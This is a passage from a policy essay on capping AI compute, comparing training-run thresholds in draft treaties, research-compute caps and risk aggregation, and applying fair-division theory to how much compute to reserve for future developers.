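*Taking control* (2023) recommended that governments prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, put the same ceiling into a draft treaty. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept that number in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a much more detailed draft. The two drafts treat smaller training runs differently:

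| Size of training run | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | No compute rule | No oversight |
| 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP | Developer must show it follows safeguards | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must show it follows safeguards | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on development, possession and use | Ban on training |

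In the band that needs approval, a developer would have to submit its training code and data for review and could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty text requires approval in this band, although a note in the MIRI draft describes the band as requiring only reports. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

The drafts also differ on models that already exist. Miotti's draft would outlaw any system above the ceiling, including those in use. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many for anyone to download. Their draft therefore lets people keep running these models and bans only further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

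That concession makes the agreement easier to accept, but it gives up some of the equal treatment that makes a single rule attractive. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement could keep selling it, while a newcomer could train one with at most a hundredth as much compute. The newcomer could still download an older open model.

Neither ceiling limits how many runs take place. At peak speed, sixteen H100s need about a week for 10²² FLOP, so 1,600 of them could reach 10²⁴ in the same time. At half that speed and $2 an hour per chip, the larger run would cost about $1.1 million in chip time, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. Under the MIRI draft, the number of such runs would depend on how many the inspectors approved.

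A per-actor limit can safely leave the total open if it is strict enough to make each actor's contribution to the risk negligible. Scher and colleagues, for example, chose a ceiling below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. If a run at the ceiling has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, 10,000 such runs carry a combined risk of about 1%.

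But a limit that strict would stop the leading companies from training anything like their current products. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. A limit those companies would be comfortable with would probably leave enough risk in each run for the total across runs to matter.

### Caps on the share of compute used for research

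A ceiling on training runs does not stop companies from finding better ways to train. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying only training would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. These improvements could spread to other actors during the delay, and progress could come in a burst once training resumed. MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting the research itself. Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project would instead cap the compute each company spends on it.

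*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested requiring each American company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. These example figures would leave 5% for everything else. An alternative would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, according to Parekh (2026), and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

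Larsen and Dean (2026) consider such a cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement.

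Simple arithmetic suggests that a fixed percentage cap holds back research compute for only a limited time. Lowering research's share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every seven months, like the world's, research compute will return to its earlier level after about 15 months. The size of the effect on capabilities is less certain, but it is large in the model presented in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

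New companies affect total research compute differently under a cap on the research share than under a ceiling on training runs. The five leading American developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so a 15% cap would allow about 920,000 for research. If a sixth company rented half a million of those chips and all six obeyed the cap, it would still allow about 920,000. The total rises only when a newcomer brings chips from outside the group, such as new ones or ones that used to run advertising systems. Combined with a limit on the world's chips, a cap on the research share would therefore limit total research compute however many companies there were.

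A 15% cap on the share of compute used for research is harder on newcomers than on OpenAI. Under that cap, OpenAI could have used about 260,000 H100-equivalents for research, and a start-up with 10,000 could have used 1,500. OpenAI can use the other 85% to serve its hundreds of millions of users, but a start-up with no product yet would have to rent out most of its chips. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but each exempt company would then add its full research compute to the total.

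An absolute cap would restrict start-ups less. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, proposes a hard limit on each company's total research compute, a progressive tax below that limit, and a ceiling on individual training runs as a backstop. If the limit were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a start-up with less compute than that could use all of it for research and would presumably pay little tax. But each new company could add up to 100,000 H100-equivalents to the total research compute across all companies.

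All these caps depend on verification. Lifland considers it necessary for nearly every proposal to slow AI down, short of switching off the chips.

### A legal limit on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal now in the US Congress, could impose such limits by law. Two Democratic representatives and a Republican released an outline of it in November 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, presented it as a set of federal safety requirements that states could exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would empower CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. They think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully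 automated AI research. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, which they consider a very long wait.

CAISI would have to decide what growth means for a company with no earlier model. It could let a start-up go straight to the level of the best existing model, but then the limit would not stop many companies from reaching the frontier. If it instead made each company grow at the same limited rate from wherever it began, start-ups would stay behind, as small holders do when the budget is divided according to holdings.

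### How many developers there might be

No good forecast exists of the number of companies, but Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of large models. They project the total compute available for AI, estimate how much of it goes to training, and distribute that among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017–2023. These are their cumulative totals, with 90% ranges in brackets:

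| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Early counts fit the forecast reasonably well. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's database had 24. By April 2025 Epoch AI counted 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast but within the range. The number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP has grown too. Kumar and Manning list 19 at the end of 2023, and Scher and colleagues reported 50 to 100 in mid-2025.

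Kumar and Manning's forecast may be too low because they used a database of notable models, which probably left some out, especially smaller ones. But they also assumed that compute for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which may be too high, since Stanford HAI puts the recent growth of AI chip capacity at a factor of 3.3.

A company can release several models, so 165 models do not mean 165 companies. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of all the compute used to train that year's released models. That leaves room for at most 20 developers training at that scale, and possibly only two. They expected the number to rise, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. But Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. The number of companies that can match the largest training runs may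 therefore grow slowly, even while the number that can pass any fixed threshold grows fast.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how AI capabilities can spread to more developers while the biggest spenders stay ahead. When a dollar buys more computation, or algorithms use computation better, more developers can afford a given level of performance. The paper calls this the access effect. Every developer also gets more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders keep their lead. The paper calls this increase the performance effect.

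Their examples show how fast costs can fall. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. The cost of reaching that level then falls about 4.2-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $24 million in a year, $5.6 million in two years and $1.3 million in three. A great many organizations could pay $1.3 million for a training run, while only a few dozen might pay $100 million.

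A uniform ceiling on training may add to the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their better models for defense, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Under a binding ceiling, the leaders can no longer stay ahead by spending more, and newcomers catch up. More developers would then be at the same level, with none far enough ahead to provide this defense. Supporters of the MIRI agreement could reply that the models needed for such a defense are too dangerous to build.

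### Adding up the risks

If each developer independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk is about 1% for ten developers and 9.5% for a hundred.

A planner can also work backward from the combined risk *R* that the world will tolerate. If *n* developers share it equally, each may create a risk of

*p* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*)

which is very close to *R*/*n* when *R* is small. The last column of the table divides a budget of 1% a year.

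| Developers | Combined risk if each creates 0.1% | Risk allowed to each under a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.020% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0010% |

If the developers all relied on one safety method with a hidden flaw, the combined risk could stay near 0.1% however many there were. But if competition from new rivals made every developer take less care over safety, doubling each one's risk to 0.2%, a hundred developers would create a combined risk of 18%.

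The most direct per-actor limit would be on risk itself, which Lifland and colleagues consider the ideal if governments could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. Each company could choose how to comply, perhaps by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute. They give "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a maximum. One company at that limit would create a risk of about 11% a year, and ten such companies, if their risks were independent, would together create about 70%. Companies might stay well below the limit, but a maximum chosen with one company in mind can allow an intolerable total risk when there are ten.

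Experience would not show whether the assessors were right, because ten developers, each with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per year, would go a century on average before the first one. Lifland and colleagues accept that risk assessment is subjective and that this makes the scheme vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

### Lowering the limit later

Defenders of per-actor limits can reply that the authorities need not get the number right the first time, because they can tighten the limit as developers multiply or algorithms improve. Under Miotti's treaty, a conference would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, with the expectation that they will fall. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States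 and China both approved it.

Efficiency gains alone would require steep cuts to these limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. In a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, below which the MIRI draft requires no oversight. The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, and after about two and a half years inspectors would have to monitor single H100s. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that efficiency improves slightly faster, by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

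Scher and colleagues conclude that verification could remain tolerable for only a few years of continued algorithmic progress, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore propose restricting research as well. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of normal progress. An annual conference could easily meet too late to respond to the next such invention.

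Some thresholds avoid this problem by moving with the frontier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with little change through 2028. Regulators could plan their staffing around a number like that. But this kind of threshold rises as the largest models grow, so it doesn't cap anything, and a model that drops out of the top 20 is as capable as before.

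Tightening the limit because more developers have arrived is harder to justify to the existing ones. If the world tolerates a total risk of 1% and the number of developers grows from 10 to 100, each of the first ten has to cut its risk by 90%, although none of them has become more careless. A limit that falls whenever a developer joins is equivalent to dividing a fixed total equally. The first ten would again have a reason to keep newcomers out, and everyone would again need to know how many developers to expect before investing.

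Who would bear the cuts also depends on what the authorities limit. A lower training ceiling restricts only future runs, so companies that already have powerful models keep them and latecomers bear most of the burden. A lower cap on research compute applies to every company at once, which is fairer to latecomers but gives the largest developers much more reason to oppose it.

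## How much to hold back for actors who may never arrive

An authority that wants to give newcomers part of a fixed total has to reserve that part before knowing whether they will come. Latecomers get almost nothing if the reserve is too small, and compute that the present actors could have used sits idle if it is too large. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem for food banks, medical supplies and shared computer clusters. The size of the reserve depends partly on ethics and partly on whether the authority can change a share after granting it.

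### A worked example

Suppose a treaty allows 100 units of compute, where a unit might be 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a stock budget, so actors can use each unit only once. Ten actors exist now. Later, either 30 more arrive or none do, with equal probability. The authority gives each present actor *x* units and holds the remaining 100 − 10*x* in reserve. If the 30 latecomers arrive, they divide the reserve equally. If nobody arrives, the reserve stays unused, because for now the authority cannot increase or reduce a share after granting it.

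Let each actor's benefit be the natural logarithm of its share. Doubling a share then adds the same benefit whether it grows from 1 unit to 2 or from 10 to 20, so an extra unit matters more to an actor that has few. Logarithms are a common choice. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a sum of logarithms to define the ideal division when the authority knows how many people there are. With one resource, that sum is largest when the whole supply is divided equally.

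An authority that ignores latecomers sets *x* at 10. One that wants the highest expected total benefit maximizes

10 × ln *x* + ½ × 30 × ln((100 − 10*x*)/30)

Raising *x* slightly adds benefit for the present actors at a rate of 10/*x* and costs the latecomers 150/(100 − 10*x*) in expectation. The gain and the cost are equal when *x* is 4. In general, for a budget *B* with *N*₀ actors now and an expected number E[*N*₁] of newcomers, this total rule is

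*x* = *B*/(*N*₀ + E[*N*₁])

which here is 100/(10 + 15).

If the authority instead wants the highest expected average benefit per actor, it divides the total benefit in each future by the number of actors in that future before taking the expectation. The result is

*x* = *B* × E[1/(*N*₀ + *N*₁)]

An equal share would be 10 units if none of the potential actors arrived and 2.5 if all of them did. This average rule gives each present actor the mean of the two, 6.25 units.

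Finally, an authority may want to protect the worst-off actor in the largest population that could arise. It then divides the budget by 40 from the start, so *x* is 2.5. The table also includes a milder version of this worst-case rule, which maximizes the expected benefit of whichever actor ends up worst off:

| Rule | Share of each present actor | Reserve, unused if nobody comes | Share of each latecomer, if 30 come |
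|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest expected average benefit | 6.25 | 37.5 | 1.25 |
| Highest expected benefit of the worst-off | 5 | 50 | 1.67 |
| Highest expected total benefit | 4 | 60 | 2 |
| Protect the worst-off in the largest population | 2.5 | 75 | 2.5 |

### The ethical views behind the numbers

Keeping no reserve suits people who think that only existing actors have claims. They can point out that the latecomers may never exist, while an idle reserve would deprive the ten present actors of real benefits. But if the latecomers do come, they get nothing, and their benefit, measured as the logarithm of what they receive, is minus infinity. Anyone who gives that benefit any weight will therefore hold something back.

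The total rule weights each actor's benefit only by the chance that the actor arrives, regardless of when. Each latecomer has a 50% chance of arriving, so its benefit counts half as much as a present actor's, and it gets 2 units instead of 4.

The average rule suits someone who imagines first learning which future occurs and then having an equal chance of being any actor in it. In the crowded future, each actor is one of 40, so a latecomer carries little weight and gets a fifth of a present actor's share. The usual objection is that the rule gives each newcomer less weight just because other newcomers also arrived.

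The worst-case rule combines two judgments: that the worst-off matter most, and that the authority should plan for the most crowded future, however unlikely. Someone can accept the first without the second, and would then give each present actor 5 units instead of 2.5.

These rules differ most when a huge number of latecomers is possible but unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10,000 latecomers arrive and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of latecomers is 100, so the total rule gives each present actor 0.91 units and holds back 91% of the budget, which will almost certainly go unused. The average rule gives each present actor 9.9 units, and the worst-case rule gives each 0.01. If AI agents counted as claimants, their ability to copy themselves would make such a forecast realistic, and the choice between totals and averages would matter more than any refinement of the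 forecast.

The total rule's result also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra compute levels off. If benefit were the square root of an actor's share, which levels off more slowly than a logarithm, each present actor would get 5.7 units. If it were −1 divided by the share, which levels off faster, each would get 3.2. Nobody has measured this curve for countries or AI companies, so a planner should treat the 4 units as a rough guide. With the logarithm and only a 10% chance of 30 latecomers, the total rule gives each present actor 7.7 units and the average rule 9.25, while the worst-case rule still gives 2.5.

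### When nobody can change a share

*Online Cake Cutting* (Walsh, 2010) introduced a version of the problem in which people arrive at a tea party over time and some have to leave early, so the host must start cutting the cake before everyone is there. In the published version's formal definition (2011), the host knows how many guests are still to come, and each guest gets a whole portion at once and leaves.

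Walsh suggests that arrivals over time may even make fairness easier to achieve, because people might not envy cake that disappeared before they came. This seems too optimistic for compute. A company that arrives in 2035 will know who trained which models in 2030, and will have to compete with those models. Walsh's fairness conditions are also weak, because a host can satisfy them by giving the whole cake to the first guest, as Walsh pointed out and Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014) note in *No Agent Left Behind*.

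Sinclair and colleagues study how to divide a fixed supply among an unknown number of people, using the example of a mobile food pantry that visits a series of sites. The operator knows from past visits roughly how many people to expect, but sees the actual number at each site only on arrival. The ideal share per person is the total load divided by the total number of people, but no method can always achieve it. Suppose there are two sites, and either one or two people may be waiting at the second. The ideal share at the first site depends on which it is, but the operator has to hand out food there before finding out.

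The operator must therefore accept some envy, meaning a gap between the largest and smallest shares, or some waste. In the compute example the exchange rate is simple. When 30 latecomers come, envy is the present actor's share minus the latecomer's, and when nobody comes, the waste is the whole reserve:

waste = 75 − 7.5 × envy

The total rule could lead to 2 units of envy and 60 units of waste, while the average rule could lead to 5 and 37.5. Eliminating all envy could waste 75 units.

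The tradeoff between envy and waste is much better with many sites. Sinclair and colleagues prove that if an operator limits envy to *L* over *T* sites, the waste must be at least roughly the smaller of 1/*L* and √*T*. For 10,000 sites, ignoring constants, the operator could eliminate envy by leaving about 100 units unused, or 1% of a load with one unit per site. Allowing a gap of 0.05 units between people cuts the waste to about 20 units.

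Their method, Guarded-Hope, achieves this with two share sizes. The operator calculates a lower share that should be safe to promise everyone and an upper share slightly above it. People get the upper share as long as enough food would remain to give everyone still expected the lower one.

A compute authority could copy the method, but not the favorable results. Sinclair and colleagues assume that the number of people at each site varies independently, so a crowded site tends to offset a quiet one. The number of new AI actors probably depends on a few large events, such as a new algorithm that makes training cheap or a decision by several governments to build national models. If one event is equally likely to bring 30 newcomers or none, there are too few other events to offset it.

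An authority may also be unsure what newcomers will need. *Single-or-Sample* (Chawla, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to share a set of indivisible items among claimants who arrive one at a time and have different needs. The allocator knows how many will come but not what they will want. To set a claimant's benchmark, suppose it divided all the items as evenly as it could into as many bundles as there are claimants. The benchmark is the value to that claimant of the worst bundle. The paper's method gives every claimant at least 1/24 of this benchmark with probability at least 0.4.

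That is a weak guarantee, but much of the difficulty comes from single items that are worth a great deal to some claimant. Without such items, a guarantee of 1/12 is possible, with a probability of about 99.5% for 100 claimants. An authority would be close to this easier case if it handed out hours of computing time rather than entire data centers.

### Adding to shares later

The ethical disagreement disappears if the authority can top up shares later and waiting does no harm. The authority gives each of the ten present actors 2.5 units now and holds back 75. If the 30 latecomers arrive, they get 2.5 each. If nobody comes, each present actor gets another 7.5. Shares are equal and every unit is used in both cases, so the same plan gives the highest total, the highest average and the best result for the worst-off. Starting with less than 2.5 would lead to the same final shares, but the present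 actors would wait unnecessarily for units that are safe to give them now.

Waiting does have a drawback when early compute produces a lead over rivals or an earlier medical discovery. If a unit handed out later is worth half as much as one handed out now, the total rule gives each present actor about 2.9 units at the start. If a late unit is worth a tenth as much, the figure is 3.7, still below the 4 units that are best when the authority cannot top up at all. Delay has to reduce a unit's value a great deal before it justifies handing out much more at the start.

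In the example, everyone eventually learns whether there are 10 actors or 40. A real authority might never be sure that nobody else is coming, so it would have to release the reserve in stages as new arrivals became less likely. Each release would carry the same kind of risk as the original decision, but with less of the budget at stake.

Kash and colleagues analyze shares that an allocator can increase but never reduce, as in a university computer cluster where professors join over time and commit their allotments to long projects. The allocator knows from the start that *n* users will eventually arrive, and once *k* have arrived, they are jointly entitled to *k*/*n* of each resource. If the number of actors in the compute example were certain to reach 40, the first ten would be entitled to 25 units, or 2.5 each. An authority that doesn't know the final number would have to use the largest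 plausible one to be as safe.

Kash and colleagues prove that when at least three users share at least two resources, no method can always prevent envy while making full use of what the users present are entitled to, even if the total number of users is known. Suppose three countries share processors and memory. The first needs nine times as large a fraction of the processors as of the memory, and the second has the opposite needs. Once both have arrived, they are together entitled to two thirds of each resource. To use up two thirds of either one, the allocator has to give one of the countries at least 60% of the resource it needs most. If that is the first country, and the third turns out to have the same needs, at most 40% of the processors are left for the third, so it will envy the first.

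Dynamic DRF allows a latecomer to envy an earlier user only if that user has received nothing since the latecomer arrived. Cautious LP holds back enough to prevent envy whatever later users need. In simulations with 2011 data from a Google cluster, both methods delivered nearly the same total. The worst-off user did better under Dynamic DRF early on and better under Cautious LP near the end. Once everyone had arrived, Cautious LP gave the worst-off user close to the best possible result. Most of the disadvantage of holding back more was therefore temporary, at least for users whose needs resembled those of Google's jobs.

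### Taking shares back

An authority that can take compute back needs no reserve. It gives the ten actors 10 units each, and if 30 more arrive, it takes 7.5 from each of the ten.

Thomson's *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) concerns how existing claimants should share the sacrifice of making room for another. Thomson's condition, population monotonicity, is that if any sacrifice is needed, all of them should contribute. Thomson adds four other conditions: the division must waste nothing, treat claimants alike whatever their names, not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's benefit, and not jump when the problem changes slightly. Only one rule satisfies all five, an extension of a bargaining solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. It gives every claimant the same fraction of the most it could gain from the whole budget, and makes that fraction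 as large as possible.

Under this rule, identical claimants get equal shares. Suppose instead that one country could use all 100 units and another only 20, and that each places the same value on every unit it can use. They get 83.3 and 16.7 units, five sixths of what each could use. If a third country arrives that could use 80, the fraction falls to a half, and the three get 50, 10 and 40. Each of the original countries loses 40% of its share. Newcomers do well under the rule, but it gives large shares to countries that already have the industry to use them, which supporters of equal shares per person would reject.

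Changing everyone's share at each arrival could be very disruptive. Google's cluster manager, Borg, can limit how many running tasks an update interrupts. In *Dynamic Fair Resource Division*, Vardi, Psomas and Friedman (2022) work out how fair a division can be when each arrival may reduce only a few holders' shares. They measure fairness by dividing the smallest share by what each holder would get under an equal split.

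Suppose up to three users share one resource, and only one existing user may lose anything at each arrival. If the allocator splits the resource in half for two users, it can split only one half when the third arrives. The shares are then a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the smallest is 75% of an equal share. The allocator can do better by giving the first two users 4/7 and 3/7. When the third arrives, it splits the 4/7 in half, and the smallest share never falls below 6/7, or about 86%, of an equal share.

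Larger groups do nearly as well. If one user gives something up at each arrival, the smallest share is at least 72.7% of an equal share for up to 100 users, and at least 72.1% for up to a billion. If five users give something up at each arrival, it stays above about 91%. Even if one user gives something up only once every 20,000 arrivals, everyone is guaranteed a tenth of an equal share. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that the guarantee shrinks only logarithmically as the time between these cuts grows.

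These results suit an authority with no idea how many actors to expect, because they require no forecast and keep the whole budget in use as long as at least one actor gives up part of its share at each arrival. In the compute example, the ten present actors would each have at least 7.2 units while they were alone, and if 30 more came, nobody would have less than 1.8. The total rule without taking back gives latecomers slightly more, 2 units each, but limits the present actors to 4 each.

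However, an authority can take back only what an actor has not used, and actors with a stock budget might use it early. In the example, equal shares are possible only if no present actor has used more than 2.5 units when the latecomers arrive. The power to take compute back therefore protects latecomers only if they arrive early or the authority limits how fast actors can use their budgets.

A compromise can protect part of what holders have. *Redividing the Cake* (Segal-Halevi, 2016) shows that a redivision can always give everyone at least a fraction *r* of an equal share and let every old holder keep at least a fraction *w* of its previous value, as long as *r* + *w* is at most 1. When the sum is larger, this is impossible in some cases, for instance when one landowner holds everything and many landless people arrive.

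With *r* and *w* at one half, a half-and-half mix of the old division and an equal one would give each of the ten old holders 6.25 units and each latecomer 1.25. The average rule produced the same shares, but here the authority needs no reserve, and every unit is in use before the latecomers arrive.

The guarantee relies on cutting the resource into many scattered pieces. If each claimant needs one connected piece, as a company might need one large cluster instead of chips in 40 places, no fixed positive fractions *r* and *w* are always achievable together. For this case, Segal-Halevi gives a weaker guarantee, in which everyone gets at least a third of an equal share and, for example, at least two thirds of the claimants keep at least a third of what they had.

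### Budgets that renew

If the 100 units renew every year, the authority can divide them again each year and needs no reserve. Holding back units this year would help next year's arrivals only if the authority let unused units carry over.

The authority needs a reserve again if it promises shares for several years at a time. Under five-year permits of which a fifth expire each year, the ten actors would still hold 80 units after the first expiry. If the 30 latecomers received all the expired permits, they would start with 0.67 units each and would not reach 2.5 until the fourth year. A reserve could shorten that wait, so an authority that grants longer permits to encourage investment should also hold more back.

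*Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) studies a food bank that receives random donations and can store up to *M* units. It loses food when the store overflows and has to buy more when the store runs out. If everyone always gets the same amount, these losses shrink only in proportion to 1/*M*, so doubling the storage halves them. If the food bank allows a little inequality, giving slightly more when the store is full and slightly less when it is low, the losses shrink exponentially as *M* grows.

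The benefit of holding back part of the budget depends on whether it can be stored. A government can let actors save an unused right to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody can store an idle hour on a chip. Onyeze and colleagues also compare shares across all periods. By that measure, giving ten actors 10 units each this year and 40 actors 2.5 units each next year creates an envy of 7.5, even though shares are equal within each year. Whether this is unfair depends on how much the first year's compute still benefits the actors who had it.

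### What a forecast needs to contain

Most of the newest theorems, from 2025 and 2026, cover the reverse case, in which the claimants are fixed and the goods arrive one at a time. An example is an authority that must assign each new data center as soon as it opens. These results show which kinds of forecast help someone who must commit before knowing what will arrive, but they don't directly establish how large a reserve should be.

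Without any forecast, an allocator can guarantee very little. Researchers in this setting usually accept a division if nobody would envy anyone else's bundle once one item was removed from it. *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* (2026) reports that no deterministic method can guarantee any positive fraction of this standard. According to *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (2026), similar negative results hold even when the allocator knows how many goods will come.

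A modest forecast helps a lot. If the allocator knows only the value of the best single item for each claimant, it can guarantee everyone 19/30 of a proportional share, counting one extra item from outside the claimant's own bundle. A frequency prediction, which gives the number of items of each value but not their order, is more powerful. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) shows that an allocator with this prediction can guarantee each claimant slightly over three quarters of the worst-bundle benchmark that Chawla and colleagues use. By analogy, a compute authority might do better by estimating how many small and large claimants to expect than by predicting the year each will appear.

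Limited quotas make the problem harder. *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (Cohen, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives each claimant a budget that arriving goods use up. In AI terms, two countries with equal quotas might receive proposals for training runs one at a time and have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. A division is fair if neither country would prefer to its own runs a set that fits its quota, taken from the other country's runs or from the rejected ones, again ignoring a fixed number of runs.

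Without random choices, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of this standard, even if both countries agree on the value of each run, all runs are the same size and everyone knows how many proposals will come. The proof uses proposals that become rapidly more valuable. A country that rejects all the early ones may never get a better one, but each one it accepts leaves less room for a far more valuable run later.

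Cohen and colleagues show how to recover a guarantee. If claimants agree on values, and the best good is worth at most Γ times as much per unit of quota as the worst, a simple method achieves 1/Γ of the standard, ignoring one item. With Γ = 4, that is a quarter. Quotas 50% larger than those used to judge fairness would raise this to three eighths. But if Γ has no limit, no fixed amount of extra capacity is enough.

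The third way is to use a forecast. Their Plan-Reserve-Fulfill method divides the predicted goods as if the forecast were certain, reserves room for them, and accepts unexpected goods only if they fit in the remaining space. A perfect forecast reproduces the plan exactly, and errors add unfairness of at most the total value of the miscounted goods. The forecast has to predict size and value together, because knowing that ten runs will be large and ten will be valuable is not enough without knowing whether they are the same ten.

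An authority can also avoid some of these results by making random choices or allowing exchanges. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge, 2026) opens with the example of a cluster that assigns unpredictable blocks of spare chips to machine learning teams. Its randomized method favors teams that have so far received little relative to their fair share. Each team is guaranteed a fraction of a proportional share, and that fraction falls extremely slowly as the number of teams grows. The method is worse at preventing envy, because for some sequences of goods the chance of doing so even approximately is exponentially small.

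Huang and Teh's *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse* (2026) allows the allocator to reassign goods later. Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge report that it obtains guarantees even when a reassignment must not leave any affected claimant worse off. A compute authority might similarly give a holder a newer cluster in exchange for its old one, then pass the old one to a latecomer.

### Power, strategy and rivalry

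In all these models, the allocator's decisions are final, but an actor that could build 6 units of compute outside the treaty would have little reason to accept 4 inside it, regardless of the total rule.

The number of arrivals is also usually assumed to be independent of the reserve, which is unrealistic if the reserve is valuable. Suppose setting up a company that qualifies costs the equivalent of 1 unit, and the authority promises to divide the 60-unit reserve equally among all newcomers. Companies would keep arriving as long as a share was worth more than 1 unit, so about 60 would come and each would gain almost nothing. Some might be existing actors using false identities. Giving each newcomer 2 units until the reserve ran out would not stop this, because a share would still be worth twice the cost of entry, but it would prevent later arrivals from reducing the shares of the first 30.

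The total rule also becomes ambiguous once the reserve affects the number of actors. When the authority can't influence that number, adding a constant to everyone's benefit doesn't change the best division. But if a larger reserve brings more actors into existence, the authority has to decide whether one more actor with a small share improves the outcome. The logarithm can't be used to decide this because its value depends on the unit of measurement. A share of 1 unit has a benefit of 0, but the same share measured in tenths of a unit has a benefit of 2.3.

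Finally, each actor's benefit in these models depends only on its own allocation, but AI developers also care about staying ahead of one another. Suppose instead that benefit is the logarithm of an actor's share of all the compute handed out. If nobody else arrives, each of the ten actors has a tenth of the total whether the authority gave it 10 units or 2.5, so an unused reserve doesn't reduce their benefit. Both the total and the average rule then recommend 2.5 units each. But the ten would also have a stronger reason to keep newcomers out, since 30 arrivals would cut each one's share from a tenth to a fortieth even if the reserve covered every unit the newcomers received.

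Compute also differs from food because using it may endanger others. In the models, an unused reserve is pure waste, but if compute were capped because of this danger, each unused unit would make the world somewhat safer.

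## What happened when other resources were kept for newcomers

Regulators who allocate carbon permits, satellite orbits, ocean fish and airport runways have already had to guess how many newcomers to expect. Their records cover three things the models leave out: whether newcomers could use what they got, what happened to the part nobody claimed, and how many claimants applied only to collect a share.

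### Carbon permits for new factories

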